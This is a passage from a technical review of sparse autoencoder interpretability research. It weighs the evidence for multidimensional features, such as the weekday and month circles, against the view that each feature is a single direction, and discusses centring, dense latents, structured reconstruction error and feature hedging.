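where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They normalized each activation first and covered 454 combinations of model and layer. If two activations differ from the mean in unrelated directions, their cosine is about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. This is 0.5 when γ is 1, and 0.996 when γ is 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3.

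The offset breaks the assumption that subspaces pass through the origin. The smallest subspace that contains a shifted plane usually has three dimensions and includes the direction of the shift. If all planes have the same shift, these subspaces all share that direction, so the smallest angle between any two of them is zero.

Centring the activations, by subtracting their overall mean, removes this offset. In SAEs, a large offset leaves many latents permanently inactive, or dead. On AlphaFold3, centring reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. Protein and vision models had the worst offsets, while Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested. But subtracting the overall mean does not centre each feature separately. The average of all weekday activations can still be far from zero, so a researcher looking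 for the weekday circle runs PCA on those activations alone.

### Features that are rarely off

Superposition relies on few features being active at once, but some SAE latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) removed the subspace spanned by these dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the result. Almost no dense latents appeared, so the original ones reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training. Some of them track the token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and one pair affects how uncertain the model's next prediction is.

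If a model represents position, nearly every token's activation combines position with other features, which violates the assumption that each point lies in one subspace. Frequent features also count toward the number of active features that sparse recovery allows. For 10,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions, the coherence condition guarantees recovery only when at most 25 are active at once. A hundred features that were each active on 30% of tokens would exceed that limit on a typical token, contributing about 30 active features.

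Centring removes only the average contribution of these features, and whitening reduces their influence only if they have unusually large variance. Removing their subspace before clustering is more direct, but it could also remove part of the target feature.

### Errors with structure

If we treat an SAE's reconstruction as the signal and its error as noise, the noise is neither small nor random. Delisle and Tan's SAEs with 64 active latents missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component, so their errors were about 35% to 57% as long as the signal they had to reconstruct. For two perpendicular planes, Wang and Xu's limits on this ratio were 53% for random noise and 11% for noise with any structure.

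*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tried to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activations. A linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. This alone doesn't prove that the error has structure, because the error is part of the activation, so even random noise would be partly predictable from it. It is more convincing that a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length, which would not happen if the error were independent Gaussian noise of constant size.

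Larger SAE dictionaries reduced the linearly predictable part of the reconstruction error. At a fixed number of active latents, the remaining error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers tested. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that the linearly predictable part was smaller for SAEs trained only on clinical text, so general SAEs probably miss some ordinary linear features. Preprocessing can't supply features missing from the dictionary.

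### Features that occur together

Features in superposition interfere least when they are all nearly perpendicular, but training can favor overlap between related features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains why, using an autoencoder that compresses the presence of 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. Giving each word its own direction of length 1 requires weights whose squares sum to 10,000, while projecting onto the 1,000 main patterns of co-occurrence requires a sum of only 1,000. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, therefore favors the projection. Clusters of related words faded as the autoencoder grew from 200 to 800 dimensions without weight decay, but adding it brought them back.

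Related features violate both the independence and low-affinity assumptions, and they are often the hardest features to tell apart. Whitening may widen some of the angles between features, but no linear map can make 10,000 directions mutually perpendicular in 1,000 dimensions.

Correlations between features also distort the directions an SAE learns. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, where the second occurred only when the first did. The latent should have learned the first feature, but it mixed in the second at about a quarter of the strength because this lowered the reconstruction error. This effect, which they call hedging, was much weaker in wider SAEs for Gemma 2 2B but still measurable with 65,536 latents. A decoder direction with such a mixture lies in neither feature's subspace, which limits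 any method that clusters decoder directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) includes correlations and hierarchies in artificial data to test for such failures.

### Too few examples of rare features

A sample of a million activations contains only about ten examples of a feature that occurs on one token in 100,000. Ten clean points can define a plane, but each of these activations also contains many other features.

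The theory has little to offer here even for single directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a well-trained dictionary of m directions recovers feature i if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs with feature i, features are numbered from most to least common, and C is a constant. If frequency falls as $i^{-1.6}$, this guarantees a number of features proportional to $m^{0.375}$. For 131,072 directions, that is 83 times an unknown constant. Their simulations recovered a much larger share, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic.

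Preprocessing does not create more examples of a rare feature. Researchers can write prompts about the feature, as they did for the stars, but they must already know which feature they want to find.

### How well the evidence supports each case

Since none of the guarantees applies in full, each case depends on its experimental evidence.

| Case | Labels needed to find it | Effect of interventions | Comparison with a null | Support from another method |
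|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles | No | Change the answer | Only a ranking among other clusters | Labeled averages, learned blocks |
| Numbers | Yes | Change the answer | Shuffled numbers had no effect | Other shapes fit better than a plain helix |
| Character counts | Partly | Change line breaks | Little effect on other tokens | Learned dictionary units |
| Star positions | Yes | Not tested | Sphere nearly vanished for other questions | None |
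| Concepts in image classifiers | Class labels only | Tested by editing images | None, only rival methods | Not tested |
| Simplices in Gemma | No | No clear advantage over nulls | Three null clusters | None |
| Regions of activation space | No | Steer the text | Random points did as well in one of four models | Not tested |
| Perpendicular subspaces | No | Change specific behaviors | Random rotation did much worse | Known circuits in GPT-2 |
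| Blocks in language models | No | Change word probabilities | Random subspaces had no effect | Clustering also found the month circle |
| Blocks in image models | No | Selected examples | Noise check for one block | Known curve neurons |

The weekday and month circles have the best support. Researchers found them without labels, changed the model's answers by moving activations around them, and recovered the same cyclic order with other methods. Researchers have not yet run a control that counts how many circles the same search would find among matched groups of unrelated latents. The evidence is also much stronger for a shared plane than for a continuous quantity, because Gupta and colleagues found little between the days on the circle.

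Most of the interventions show that a model uses a subspace, but not that it needs more than one of the subspace's dimensions. One exception is the intervention on Mistral, whose answers depended on the angle in the weekday plane.

### The argument for single directions

Single directions are simpler to work with because each latent's activation is one number and there is no block size to choose. In language models, standard SAEs also reconstructed activations better than subspace-aware SAEs with the same number of active coordinates, and their latents were somewhat easier for a language model to describe. This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of model, since block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions of image activations.

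There is also no proof that most features are multidimensional. Manual inspection of about 500 clusters in GPT-2 found three clear circles, and blocks of two directions often did no better than ordinary latents. Many latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens come in nearly opposite pairs, and each pair spans only a line.

A feature can be one-dimensional even if an SAE splits it among many latents. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs used 38 to 106 latents to reconstruct the first principal component, and that these latents changed from one training run to the next. Adding an ℓ1 penalty made the most important latents much more reproducible, because the penalty for reconstructing a line is lowest when a latent points along it. For a plane, latents in additional directions reduce the penalty further.

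Many directions in an SAE dictionary are reproducible across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different random seeds. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, and the stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable latents differed individually from run to run but together spanned similar subspaces. These subspaces are weak evidence for multidimensional features, because their effective dimension was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, and a space that large could contain many unrelated features.

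Peng and colleagues have the most developed theory that features are single directions. They assume that every activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of fixed directions. Their theorems predict that larger SAEs should keep the common features of smaller ones, and that SAEs trained on different data should share features. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

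They also found that some splitting is temporary. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less complete as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so the splitting in this case probably came from too low a limit on active latents, not from a feature with several dimensions.

Peng and colleagues argue that correlated atoms can produce circles, so circles do not refute the theory. They selected 12 latents related to months and ran PCA on the latents' activity, without their directions, for all 366 dates. The result still showed the geometry of the calendar. The activity of eight other latents likewise showed the geometry of colors. They chose both sets by inspection, so these examples show that single directions can describe a manifold, but not that the model built the manifold from them.

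The theory also excludes planar circles by assumption. If at most K atoms are active at once, the matrix A of atomic directions must satisfy

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where γ is now a fixed positive constant. Three directions in one plane always have a combination that cancels to zero, so once K is at least 2, a plane can contain at most two atoms. Two non-negative atoms cannot cover a full circle. The 12 months would therefore need directions that span 12 dimensions, and their circle would come only from how their activity is correlated.

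The two accounts differ measurably in how many dimensions the months span. A purely planar circle spans two dimensions, 12 atoms span 12, and a circle with ripples can span any even number in between. The best subspaces that Feucht and colleagues found for swapping months had eight dimensions, the most they tried, so the true number could be higher.
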